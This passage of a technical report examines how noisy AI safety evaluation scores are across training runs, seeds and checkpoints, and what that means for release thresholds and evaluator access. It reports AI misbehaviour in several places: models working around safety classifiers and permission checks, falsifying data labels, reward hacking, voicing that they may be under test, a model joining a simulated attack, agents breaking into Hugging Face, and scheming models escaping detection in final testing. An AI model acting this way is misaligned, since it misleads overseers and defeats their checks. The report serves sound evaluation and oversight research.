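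Different runs also rarely gave opposite results. In about 0.2% of comparisons, a model failed on a prompt at least 90% of the time in one run and at most 10% in another. On the tenth of prompts where a model failed most, a model from another run of the same recipe failed about 7% less often. A list of weaknesses found in one run is therefore a good starting point for testing the next, although the ranking within the list is much less stable. Many of the prompts came from 91 templates. The template that succeeded most often against one model was also the most successful against a second model in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

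### The same seed does not reproduce the run

In DataDecide, the pretraining seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues tested whether reusing a seed gives the same model by repeating one pretraining run twice from identical starting weights. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 within a single run.

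Reruns with the same seed diverge because of the rounding problem that also makes answers vary at temperature 0, and training compounds the differences. In short tests, the weights differed by a few millionths after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be.

Even the small advantage of sharing a seed is doubtful. It rests on three pairs of runs, and on harmless prompts the same-seed runs were less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). The team also trained two models that each shared either the starting weights or the data order with an existing run, and neither made a detectable difference. The 95% interval for that result is only about ±0.008, but it reflects variation across the experiment's thousands of prompts. The more important variation here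 is across base models, and there were only four. Leaving out one base model at a time gives a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, so the experiment could have missed a much larger effect.

Publishing the seed therefore doesn't let others reproduce the model, at least with ordinary training software. Changing the seed is just a convenient way to get another run.

### How often a model fails

The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails overall than for which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in overall failure rates into three parts.

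| Source | Share of variance (95% interval) | Standard deviation, in points | Share with a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% (12–70%) | 3.5 | 23% |
| Pretraining run | 32% (16–59%) | 2.7 | 49% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% (11–37%) | 2.1 | 28% |

The study doesn't establish that the recipe matters more than the run, because the intervals are wide and the ranking of the two depends on the judge. On harmless prompts, where refusing is a mistake, the run accounted for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%. How often a model refuses harmless requests seems to depend mostly on chance in pretraining, at least for these models.

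The standard deviations show how well a few models can represent a recipe:

error variance = σ²(run)/n_run + σ²(safety seed)/(n_run × n_seed)

Here n_run is the number of pretraining runs, and n_seed is the number of safety-training seeds for each. With one model, the error is √(2.7² + 2.1²), or about 3.4 points. Using four safety-training seeds on a single pretraining run lowers this only to 2.9, because more seeds don't reduce the 2.7 points that come from the pretraining run. Two pretraining runs with one seed each lower it to 2.4, and three lower it to 2.0. Sampling noise was only 0.15 points, since each model gave more than 64,000 answers. An error bar based on sampling noise alone would have been more than 20 times too small for a claim about the recipe.

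An error of 3.4 points is about as large as the typical difference between recipes, so comparing one model from each of two recipes often ranks the recipes incorrectly. The team checked every such comparison against the recipes' six-model averages and found the order reversed 23.4% of the time. The reversal rate was 45% for recipes less than one point apart, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 0.6% for recipes at least eight points apart. The six-model averages are uncertain and include the models being compared. The standard deviations above imply a reversal rate of about 25% against the true order.

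### The judge and the safety data

The judge in this study overcounted failures. It marked 52.8% of answers as failures, but the estimate fell to 27.8% when corrected using a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand. The judge missed few real failures, but only about half of the answers it flagged were failures according to the human labels. Errors and differences in the overall failure rate are therefore roughly half as large as they appear on the judge's scale.

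The correlations are less sensitive to overcounting by the judge, since overcounting in the same proportion everywhere leaves them unchanged. To find out whether repeated judge errors had created the gap between same-run and different-run pairs, the two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. Without the correction for attenuation, the gap was 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) using their labels and 0.203 using the judge's. Some gap is clearly present in the answers themselves, but the human sample is too small to rule out that the judge exaggerated it considerably.

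A more important limit is that all 150 models had the same safety training. Chang and colleagues also trained some of the base models on different public safety data. Within this new set, models from the same pretraining run were again much more alike than models from different runs (correlations of 0.966 and 0.788). But the correlation between two copies of one pretraining run that had received different safety data was only 0.558. That is lower than the correlation between two separate runs with the same safety data, and the team had predicted the reverse. Nearly all of the drop came from one collection of prompts, whose training examples were in the original safety data but not in the replacement.

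The overall failure rate also fell, from 49% to 25% by the judge's count for the main recipe, which is several times larger than any change from a new seed. The pretraining run determines much of a model's pattern of failures only while the safety training stays fixed, and developers often change their safety training.

### Fine-tuning with several seeds

Most developers who adapt an existing model do no pretraining, so the randomness that matters to them comes from fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless sets of instructions, five times each with different seeds. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter model after four passes through the data, that share ranged from 0.73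 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

Some of that range is sampling noise, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 prompts and a rate near 0.78, this noise has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five scores that differed only by noise would span about 4.6 points on average. The observed range is nearly twice that, so the seed probably contributed. But this range is the widest of many in the study, so the typical effect is smaller.

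Every fine-tuned model in this comparison was substantially more harmful than the model it started from, whichever seed was used. Temperature had a smaller, less certain effect. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded the opposite.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show how to do the statistics with each training run as one data point. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to get credit without solving them, and which can make the model misaligned more broadly. Hoping to prevent that broader misalignment, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the model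 could cheat on. The documents appeared to increase misalignment. Four runs with the documents had misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55, and five runs without them had scores from 0.25 to 0.36.

The error bars in Jose and Stastny's main chart come from resampling test results pooled across runs, which they note can understate the variation between runs. In an appendix, they reduce each run to one score and apply an exact permutation test. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into a group of four and a group of five. Only the actual division gives a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008.

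That is also the smallest p-value this design can produce, however many answers each model gives. With three runs on each side, there are only 20 ways to split the six runs evenly between the two sides, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and this test can't reach the 5% level. With four runs on each side it can, because the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

A rerun has to repeat every training stage that the claim is about, but the nine runs repeat only the reinforcement learning. All four runs with the documents apparently started from a single model trained on them, so the experiment can't show how much repeating the document training would have changed the result.

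### When runs share a starting model

Deciding what to count is harder when a study covers several models. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) tested training methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. They first fine-tuned seven open models to show one of four kinds of bad behaviour, then applied the methods and measured the change. They used five seeds for each model of 7 to 20 billion parameters and one seed for each of the two 70-billion-parameter models.

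One method reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in about a fifth of the runs. (Elsewhere the paper gives the average reduction as 21.5 points.) Because the effects varied so much, Africa and Mani mainly report how many runs showed a decrease and how many showed an increase.

The 28.6 points combine variation between models with variation between seeds, and the conclusion depends heavily on which is larger. This method's result comes from 25 runs, five for each of five models. If all the variation were between seeds, the runs would be independent and the 95% interval for the average change would be about −40 to −16 points. If it were all between models, there would be only five independent observations and the interval would be about −63 to +8 points. The average for these five models would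 still be a reduction, but it would be weak evidence that a sixth model would show one.

The effect of consistency training on sycophancy, another of the behaviours, differed greatly between models. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had almost no effect in the version trained to follow instructions.

The same problem affects the paper's results on model size. All ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models increased reward hacking, whereas most runs on smaller models reduced it. If the ten runs were independent, this would be strong evidence (p = 0.002). But they consist of five methods, each applied once to each of two starting models. If the methods behave alike on a given starting model, there are effectively only two observations, and the p-value is 0.5. Africa and Mani rightly call these results exploratory.

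### Models that developers train only once

Nobody has repeated the 150-model experiment on a frontier model, and the computation required makes it unlikely that anyone will soon. Chang and colleagues cite a study that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different starting weights, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each, and frontier models are far larger.

Some of the result may carry over to larger models, because the rounding differences that make two runs diverge don't disappear with size, and the gap between same-run and different-run pairs appeared at all three sizes the team tested. The gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. That range is too narrow to extrapolate from, and the trend isn't consistent, since the gap grew with size when the team counted only harmful answers instead of all non-refusals.

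Frontier models are also trained differently, in ways that could make the variation between runs larger or smaller. Their safety training is much more extensive, and the experiment with new safety data suggests that it could override much of what the pretraining run contributes. But their training also includes long reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out, and the four runs in *Shallow Beliefs* that shared documents and settings still ended between 0.37 and 0.55. Later stages may therefore add more variation than the 2.1 points found here. Earlier work on BERT-style models, cited by Chang and colleagues, found that a new fine-tuning seed changed predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. The stage that contributes the most variation evidently depends on the kind of model and the task.

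For a developer with one run, claims about the finished model are unaffected, because users will only ever get those weights.

Test results can also carry over to later versions built on the same pretraining run. The 1-billion-parameter models kept almost exactly the same pattern of failures when the safety data was unchanged, but not when it was new. A developer who changes the safety data should therefore test for weaknesses again from the beginning.

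A developer can study the effect of a change in post-training without repeating pretraining. The comparison needs several post-training runs with the change and several without it, all starting from the same base model. Chang and colleagues used about 745 processor-hours to pretrain one model and about 30, or 4% as much, to post-train it. The conclusion may not hold for a different base model.

One run can't support a claim that new pretraining data made a model safer than its predecessor. The comparison has only one model per recipe, and the safety training has usually changed as well. A very large difference may still be convincing, as the recipes eight points apart suggest. To judge whether the difference is large enough, the developer could train small models several times on each recipe and measure the spread between runs. The developer should state next to the result that this assumes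 the spread also applies to the large model.

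## Using unstable scores in safety decisions

A release decision concerns one trained model, so variation between training runs doesn't matter, but the other sources of error still do. A score on the wrong side of a limit can lead developers to release a dangerous model with light safeguards or hold back a harmless one.

### Low scores and rare failures

Most faults in a dangerous-capability evaluation lower the score, so a low score can mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the tester failed to draw it out (failed elicitation). Rerunning the test doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model that refuses half the questions will refuse about half of them again.

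Anthropic had this problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on biology. Refusals tended to lower scores in expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known biological weapons, so Anthropic took several of these scores from a helpful-only version of the model. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

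Errors in a propensity evaluation can go in either direction, but the main difficulty is that behaviour too rare to show up in a test can still matter in use. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test of 200 prompts has a 2% chance of catching at least one case, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 prompts. At the same rate, a product that gives ten million answers a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily. A developer can learn more about behaviour this rare from one confirmed case than from a test average that shows none.

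### When a score is close to the threshold

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete 50% of a set of hazardous tasks. The release candidate scores 46%, with a standard error of 3 points. Only an underestimate would be dangerous here, so the developer needs a one-sided 95% upper bound:

46 + 1.645 × 3 = 50.9%

The score of 46% is below the 50% threshold, but the test does not rule out a true score of 50% or higher. A model with a true score of exactly 50% would score 46% or lower about 9% of the time. To rule out 50% with the same score, the developer would need to cut the standard error to about 2.4 points, which takes roughly one and a half times as many tasks.

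The developer could compare the score itself with 50%, or require the upper bound to be below 50%. The table shows how often each rule would exempt a model from the stronger safeguards, with the standard error still at 3 points.

| True score | Cleared if the score is below 50% | Cleared if the upper bound is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | Over 99% | 85% |
| 45% | 95% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
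| 52% | 25% | 1% |
| 55% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

The stricter rule has a drawback, since it would impose safeguards on a model with a true score of 45% about half the time. But the developer can reduce this problem by testing more, while the public can do nothing about a dangerous model that passed by luck, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter rule for severe harms.

Neither rule allows for failed elicitation. If better prompts or software would have raised the score by 5 points, the upper bound of 50.9% is 5 points too low. Developers can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level they fear. Such safety margins also help if dangerous capabilities arise unexpectedly, which is why Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

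Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic's discussion of the results gives no margin of error for either score, and a small error could have put the 0.81 on the other side of that threshold. This would not have changed the safeguards, because Anthropic already assumes that its recent models could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, and it applies the matching safeguards.

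Two models switched order on a third virology test after Anthropic updated its software for running it. The test, the Virology Capabilities Test, is a set of questions with images. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 with the new software. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable because both models scored far above the experts' average of 0.221. However, if the threshold had been 0.57, the choice of software would have determined which model crossed it.

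For more advanced capabilities, developers rely more on expert judgement, which can be just as unstable. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons. Experts rated the help that Mythos 5.1 gave them from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given any model a 4. This is somewhat reassuring, but a panel of three is less likely than a panel of thirty to include someone who would give a 4.

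In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that such decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have crossed the biology threshold. Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology, but disagrees about a threshold for automating research. One reason Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below that threshold was that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

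If both figures describe the same quantity, an estimate of 1.9 with a range up to 3 can't show that the factor is below 2. They may describe different quantities, though, since research work can speed up more than the resulting progress. This kind of threshold is hard to apply until the developer specifies the measure and how much uncertainty it will accept.

### Which version developers test

Anthropic generally bases its safety decisions on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Its account of Mythos 5.1 is inconsistent about which snapshots Anthropic used. The summary of the catastrophic-risk evaluations says they all ran on the final snapshot, but the biology section says several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which it calls representative.

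The choice of snapshot affects the margin of error. Suppose the 46% came from an earlier snapshot, and checkpoint noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The noise in both snapshots now separates the score from the release candidate's true value:

√(3² + 2² + 2²) = 4.1 points

The upper bound rises from 50.9% to 52.8%. The new bound still holds only if later training brought no lasting gain in capability, which is doubtful for a model in active development. A developer can check for a gain by running a quick automated test on both snapshots, ideally using helpful-only versions so that refusals don't hide it.

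Fitting a trend to the scores adds little precision. If the developer fits a straight line through five evenly spaced snapshots with the same noise, its value at the last snapshot has a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with 3 points for the last score alone. The trend is more useful for spotting mistakes. A release candidate that scores well below a rising trend may have lost the capability, but the tester should first check whether a tool broke or the model started refusing the tasks.

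Outside evaluators often receive a near-final version of a model for a short time. The dates and versions below come from Anthropic and two organisations that tested OpenAI's models: SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Apollo Research, which studies AI deception.

| Model | Tester | Version tested | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, known weapons | Anthropic | Earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores | Not stated |
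| Mythos 5.1, automated tests on novel weapons | Anthropic | Final version | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, deception and sabotage | Apollo Research | Near-final version | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | SecureBio | Early variants, then launch candidates | 18 days from access to final report |

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the launch candidates arrived on November 6, a week before the final report was due and 11 days before the public release. A tester on that schedule can repeat a short automated test on the new version, but has little time for tests that require recruiting experts.

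The most important uncertainty may be whether a score reflects the model's alignment, rather than how much it varies through sampling. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sampling noise could not plausibly explain that gap. Yet Apollo Research concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low misbehaviour rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the testing window was short and the model mentioned in 41 to 51% of samples that it might be in a test.

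Voiced awareness alone can't explain the fall in falsified labels. If the model voiced no suspicion in about half the runs of that test, and all the falsification happened in those runs, the falsification rate in them would still be only about 0.35%. The doubt must therefore be mainly about suspicion the model didn't voice, and more runs of the same test would not resolve it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model's reasoning about oversight in training separately from such reasoning in evaluations. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) distinguishes evaluations used to assess a capability level from "additional informational assessments". This second distinction helps a reader judge a safety decision, provided the developer makes it before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the developer could reclassify an unwelcome result as informational.

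### What frameworks and rules require

Most large developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify and limit severe risks. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

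These scores describe written commitments, so a developer may test more carefully than its framework requires. But if the framework sets no measurable limit, the developer has no agreed number to compare with the upper bound in a case like the 46%, and can decide after seeing the result whether it was close.

Developers' commitments to outside testing were still flexible in the versions that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Neither phrase guarantees an outside evaluator access to a particular checkpoint or a minimum number of days for testing.

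The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, is more specific about timing. Under the version published in July 2025, signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model covered by the Code's safety chapter on the EU market. During development, they run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. The Code also generally requires qualified independent evaluators. An Illinois law requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it, but an annual compliance audit could easily miss a change between two checkpoints.

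Trigger points prevent a developer from leaving every test until the end, but they don't specify how to combine the results. If the first of five checkpoints crosses a threshold and the other four do not, the developer still has to decide whether the first result was noise, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

When a developer releases the best-scoring of several checkpoints, the exaggeration in its score grows with the number compared. Suppose ten checkpoints have exactly the same misalignment rate, and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true rate:

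1.54 × 2 = 3.1 points

The checkpoint with the best score therefore looks about 3 points safer than it is, even though no single test was biased. The average overestimate is 1.7 points with three checkpoints and 4.1 points with thirty.

If the checkpoints really differ, part of the winner's advantage is real. With ten checkpoints, checkpoint noise of 2 points and sampling noise of 1.5 points, the winner will on average score nearly 4 points better than the mean. About 2.5 of those points come from real differences in the weights and will benefit users, while the other 1.4 come from luck in which answers were sampled. It is therefore sensible to choose the best-scoring checkpoint, but its winning score exaggerates how good it is. The developer can remove the exaggeration by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts and reporting only the second score.

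The peaks that shrank by 7 to 11 points come from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026). The model was a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching for information. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint at step 750 scored 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another, but only 55.6% and 35.0% with 500 questions per dataset. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed rank, although the training method that had looked best stayed ahead of the others.

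Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint could account for drops of this size. A score from 36 questions has a standard error of about 8 points here, so the best score among only three equally good checkpoints would be about 7 points too high on average. But scores also varied on the larger test, where two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset gave the same model overall averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not established why, but lists possible differences in the test files, the description of the search tool and how the software extracted answers. Using more questions made the choice of checkpoint less random but did not control for possible differences like these.

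Selection has the opposite effect in dangerous-capability tests. A tester who tries several prompts or agent set-ups and keeps the highest score tends to overstate the model's ability. The overestimate errs on the side of caution, and the tester can remove it by choosing the set-up on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half.

### Training until the tests pass

A developer whose model fails a safety test will usually change the training and test again. With repeated attempts, an unsafe model can pass by luck alone. If it has a 10% chance of passing each test, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts. Reusing the same prompts makes the attempts less independent, which lowers that figure, but it also lets the developer fit the model to those prompts.

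Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that luck is only part of the problem. When developers see bad behaviour during training, they may repair the task that rewarded it and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add examples meant to overwrite the behaviour. Each repair can be reasonable, but repeating the cycle of testing and repairing many times selects for models that pass the tests, whether or not they have the disposition the tests were meant to measure.

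This applies even to evidence that developers don't train on directly. If they repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning by adding examples of nicer reasoning, the process eventually becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning.

There is some evidence that tests can miss the disposition they are meant to detect. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model at Anthropic that showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, even though Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it. This doesn't show that training has produced the same condition in a released model. Apollo Research found that training two OpenAI models against scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, reduced misbehaviour but also made the models mention more often that they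 were being evaluated. The share of samples with such mentions rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Apollo Research says this awareness could explain part of the improvement.

A developer that finds its model helping with weapons has to repair the failure, and passing a later test is some evidence that the repair worked. That evidence is weaker if the test influenced the repair, so a developer can keep a held-out test that the training team never sees and nobody uses to choose between checkpoints. This test needs new kinds of situation as well as new prompts, because a model can learn to behave well only in familiar types of scenario. Once a failure on the held-out test leads to a repair, the test is no longer held out, and the next decision needs a new one.

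Outside evaluators can supply such tests, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra. One of its tests asks for help evading the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio ran it on an early variant of the model with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off. The variant rarely refused, unlike earlier pre-release models tested the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every request. With the full safeguards for public use in place, every variant refused all the requests.

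The finding led to a better second line of defence in case the classifiers fail. But the perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence than the same score before it would have been, because by then OpenAI knew which behaviour had failed. Refusals on that one task can't show whether the repair covers other routes to the same harm. SecureBio could test this with different-looking requests that have the same purpose and that OpenAI hasn't seen.

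### Evaluators inside the training run

Held-out tests still examine only the final model's behaviour, and Apollo Research argues that testing at that stage may be too late to detect scheming. In its analysis, a scheming model escapes detection in final testing only if it is good at judging when misbehaviour would be noticed and its reasoning is too obscure for investigators to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint might fail one of these conditions, for example by stating its aims openly, before further training removes the visible signs. Charnock and colleagues give the same reason for testing during training, writing that the released checkpoint "may show no visible trace" of what was detectable earlier.

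Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming really is much easier to detect partway through training, and it notes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model of this kind emerge on its own. Its case is that the possibility is serious enough to justify building the expertise now. It proposes three levels of access:

- tests on intermediate checkpoints, run either by the developer or by the evaluator
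- inspection of the training data, tasks and rewards
- review of a log in which the developer records what went wrong during training and how it responded

Testing checkpoints requires the least access, and it has precedents. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with a later one. These tests can run during training, so they need not delay a release.

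The log addresses the problem of repeated repairs most directly, because a reader could count the rounds of testing and retraining before a passing score and see which tests prompted the changes. Apollo Research concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable, so for now a log could inform a judgement but would not set an enforceable limit.

Noise can make a stable disposition appear to change. An evaluator who checks ten dispositions at twenty checkpoints makes 200 comparisons, and about ten will look significant at the 5% level even if nothing has changed. To look for the cause of a change, Apollo Research suggests starting with pairs of nearby checkpoints that behave very differently and inspecting only the training data between them. But among ten checkpoints with the same underlying rate and noise of 2 points, the largest gap between neighbours will average about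 5 points. The evaluator should retest both checkpoints and test others on either side before anyone searches the data.

Charnock and colleagues go further and propose that evaluators work at the developer's offices, with access comparable to that of its own staff. They recommend that these evaluators assess models continuously and that the assessments lead to detailed public reports at least every quarter. For model alignment, the evaluators would test intermediate checkpoints and read the developer's records, looking for tendencies that rise during training and then fall sharply. Such a fall could mean that a repair worked, or that the model stopped showing the behaviour in the situations the tests cover. Evaluators can't tell which from the final model's score alone, but access to the data and decisions between the checkpoints before and after the fall would help.

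Two early assessments have shown that on-site access is workable, but neither followed a disposition through training. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and the AI-assisted analysis of the records cost about $400,000. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

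Embedded evaluators would also see sensitive training methods, and their presence could change what staff are willing to discuss. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, limits on what evaluators can take off-site and a narrow right for developers to redact reports. Developers will want to act on what the evaluators find, but a test used to guide a repair no longer gives independent evidence about the repaired model. The evaluators would therefore need to reserve some tests for the release candidate, even while they help investigate the run.

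## Choosing how many checkpoints, prompts and samples to test

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on more training runs, more checkpoints, more prompts or more answers to each prompt. The best split depends on whether the evaluator is making a claim about one checkpoint, a period of training or a training recipe.

### The error of an average

The formulas of a D-study extend to checkpoints and runs. If an evaluator averages over n_run training runs, n_c checkpoints in each, n_p prompts and n_s samples per prompt, then

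error variance = σ²(run)/n_run + σ²(c)/(n_run × n_c) + σ²(cp)/(n_run × n_c × n_p) + σ²(s)/(n_run × n_c × n_p × n_s)

The four variances come from between-run differences, checkpoint noise, the checkpoint-by-prompt interaction and sampling. A claim about a single run does not involve the between-run variance.

The formula assumes that every checkpoint answers the same fixed set of prompts, that the rate has no trend within the period, and that the checkpoints are independent. If the rate changes steadily, the average describes the middle of the period. For example, if the rate rises steadily by 3 points from the first checkpoint to the last, the last checkpoint's rate is 1.5 points above the average.

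Suppose the developer can collect at most 4,000 answers on 200 prompts, all from one run. The assumed standard deviations are 1.5 points between checkpoints, 15 points for the checkpoint-by-prompt interaction and 30 points for sampling, which is the standard deviation of yes-or-no answers when the rate is 10%. The table shows the error in estimating the average rate over a period of training.

| Checkpoints | Samples per prompt | Checkpoint term | Checkpoint-by-prompt term | Sampling term | Standard error |
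|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 0.23 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Every row uses 4,000 answers, so the sampling term is constant. Spreading the answers over five checkpoints halves the error because it averages out the checkpoint noise. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2026) shows that several answers per prompt give a more precise benchmark score than one. That is true for a single model, but for a claim about a period, the extra answers help more if they come from other checkpoints.

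Using more checkpoints reduces the error less if the checkpoints differ less. If the checkpoint and interaction deviations are 0.5 and 5 points, a third of the values assumed, the error is 0.77 with one checkpoint and 0.55 with five.

The table also treats an extra checkpoint as free, but someone has to load the weights and set up the test. If that costs as much as K answers, the best number of answers per checkpoint is

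√(K × σ²(s) / (σ²(c) + σ²(cp)/n_p))

With the assumed figures, four samples on each of 200 prompts is the best choice when setting up a checkpoint takes as many resources as generating 2,400 answers. If setup takes fewer resources, it is better to test more checkpoints with fewer samples.

### Estimating the inputs

A developer can replace the assumed deviations with estimates from a pilot test that has at least two samples per prompt.

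The developer should estimate sampling noise from how much the repeated answers to each prompt vary, rather than from the spread of a few total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulates 100 yes-or-no questions answered five times each, which gives five total scores. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but the estimate from the five totals has about 500 times the variance of the prompt-by-prompt estimate.

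Checkpoint noise is harder to estimate because each checkpoint gives only one observation of it. Heineman and colleagues derive a minimum of nine checkpoints for a rough estimate. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated from nine checkpoints falls within 50% of the true value about 96% of the time. Three or four checkpoints are too few. For comparison, three judge models in Kishore's simulated ratings gave an estimate of 0.077 for the variance in their severity, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

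Wang also gives a real example of the gain from averaging over checkpoints. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint and took the same 500-question programming test. With one answer per question, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors, close to the 3.6 or so that five fully independent sets of answers would have given. However, Wang calculated these figures by resampling questions, which misses any shift affecting all of a checkpoint's answers at once. The example therefore shows that averaging reduced noise on individual questions, but not how much shared checkpoint noise remained. The test also measured correctness, and Wang notes that other kinds of test may behave differently.

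### Matching the budget to the claim

When a claim concerns only the released checkpoint and the fixed set of 200 prompts, sampling noise is the only source of error. Collecting all 4,000 answers from the released checkpoint gives a standard error of 0.47 points. If the developer spreads them over five checkpoints, the released one gets 800 answers and the standard error of its score rises to 1.06 points. Reporting the five-checkpoint average as the released model's rate gives a larger error, about 1.7 points.

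Few safety claims are only about the 200 prompts tested. Wang objects to reporting only the noise in a model's answers for the same reason, since most tests are meant to measure something beyond their own questions. If the prompts represent a larger set, the variance between prompts (125 in the developer's six-checkpoint study) and the interaction both count as error for the released checkpoint. For the same total of 4,000 answers, the full error is then 1.41 points with 200 prompts and 20 samples per prompt, but 0.63 points with 2,000 prompts and two samples per prompt.

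A claim about the recipe has a much larger error. The small models that Chang and colleagues trained varied by about 3.4 points between runs, counting both pretraining and safety-training seeds. If the developer's recipe varies as much, which is an assumption, the five-checkpoint design has an error of

√(3.4² + 0.95²) = 3.5 points

The 3.4 figure comes from single final checkpoints, so it already includes some checkpoint noise, which the sum counts twice. This hardly matters because almost all the error comes from having only one run.

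### Checkpoints that resemble their neighbours

Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so five of them may hold less information than five independent ones. If the correlation between neighbours is r, and it falls to r² two steps apart, r³ three steps apart and so on, then

effective number = n² / (n + 2[(n − 1)r + (n − 2)r² + … + r^(n−1)])

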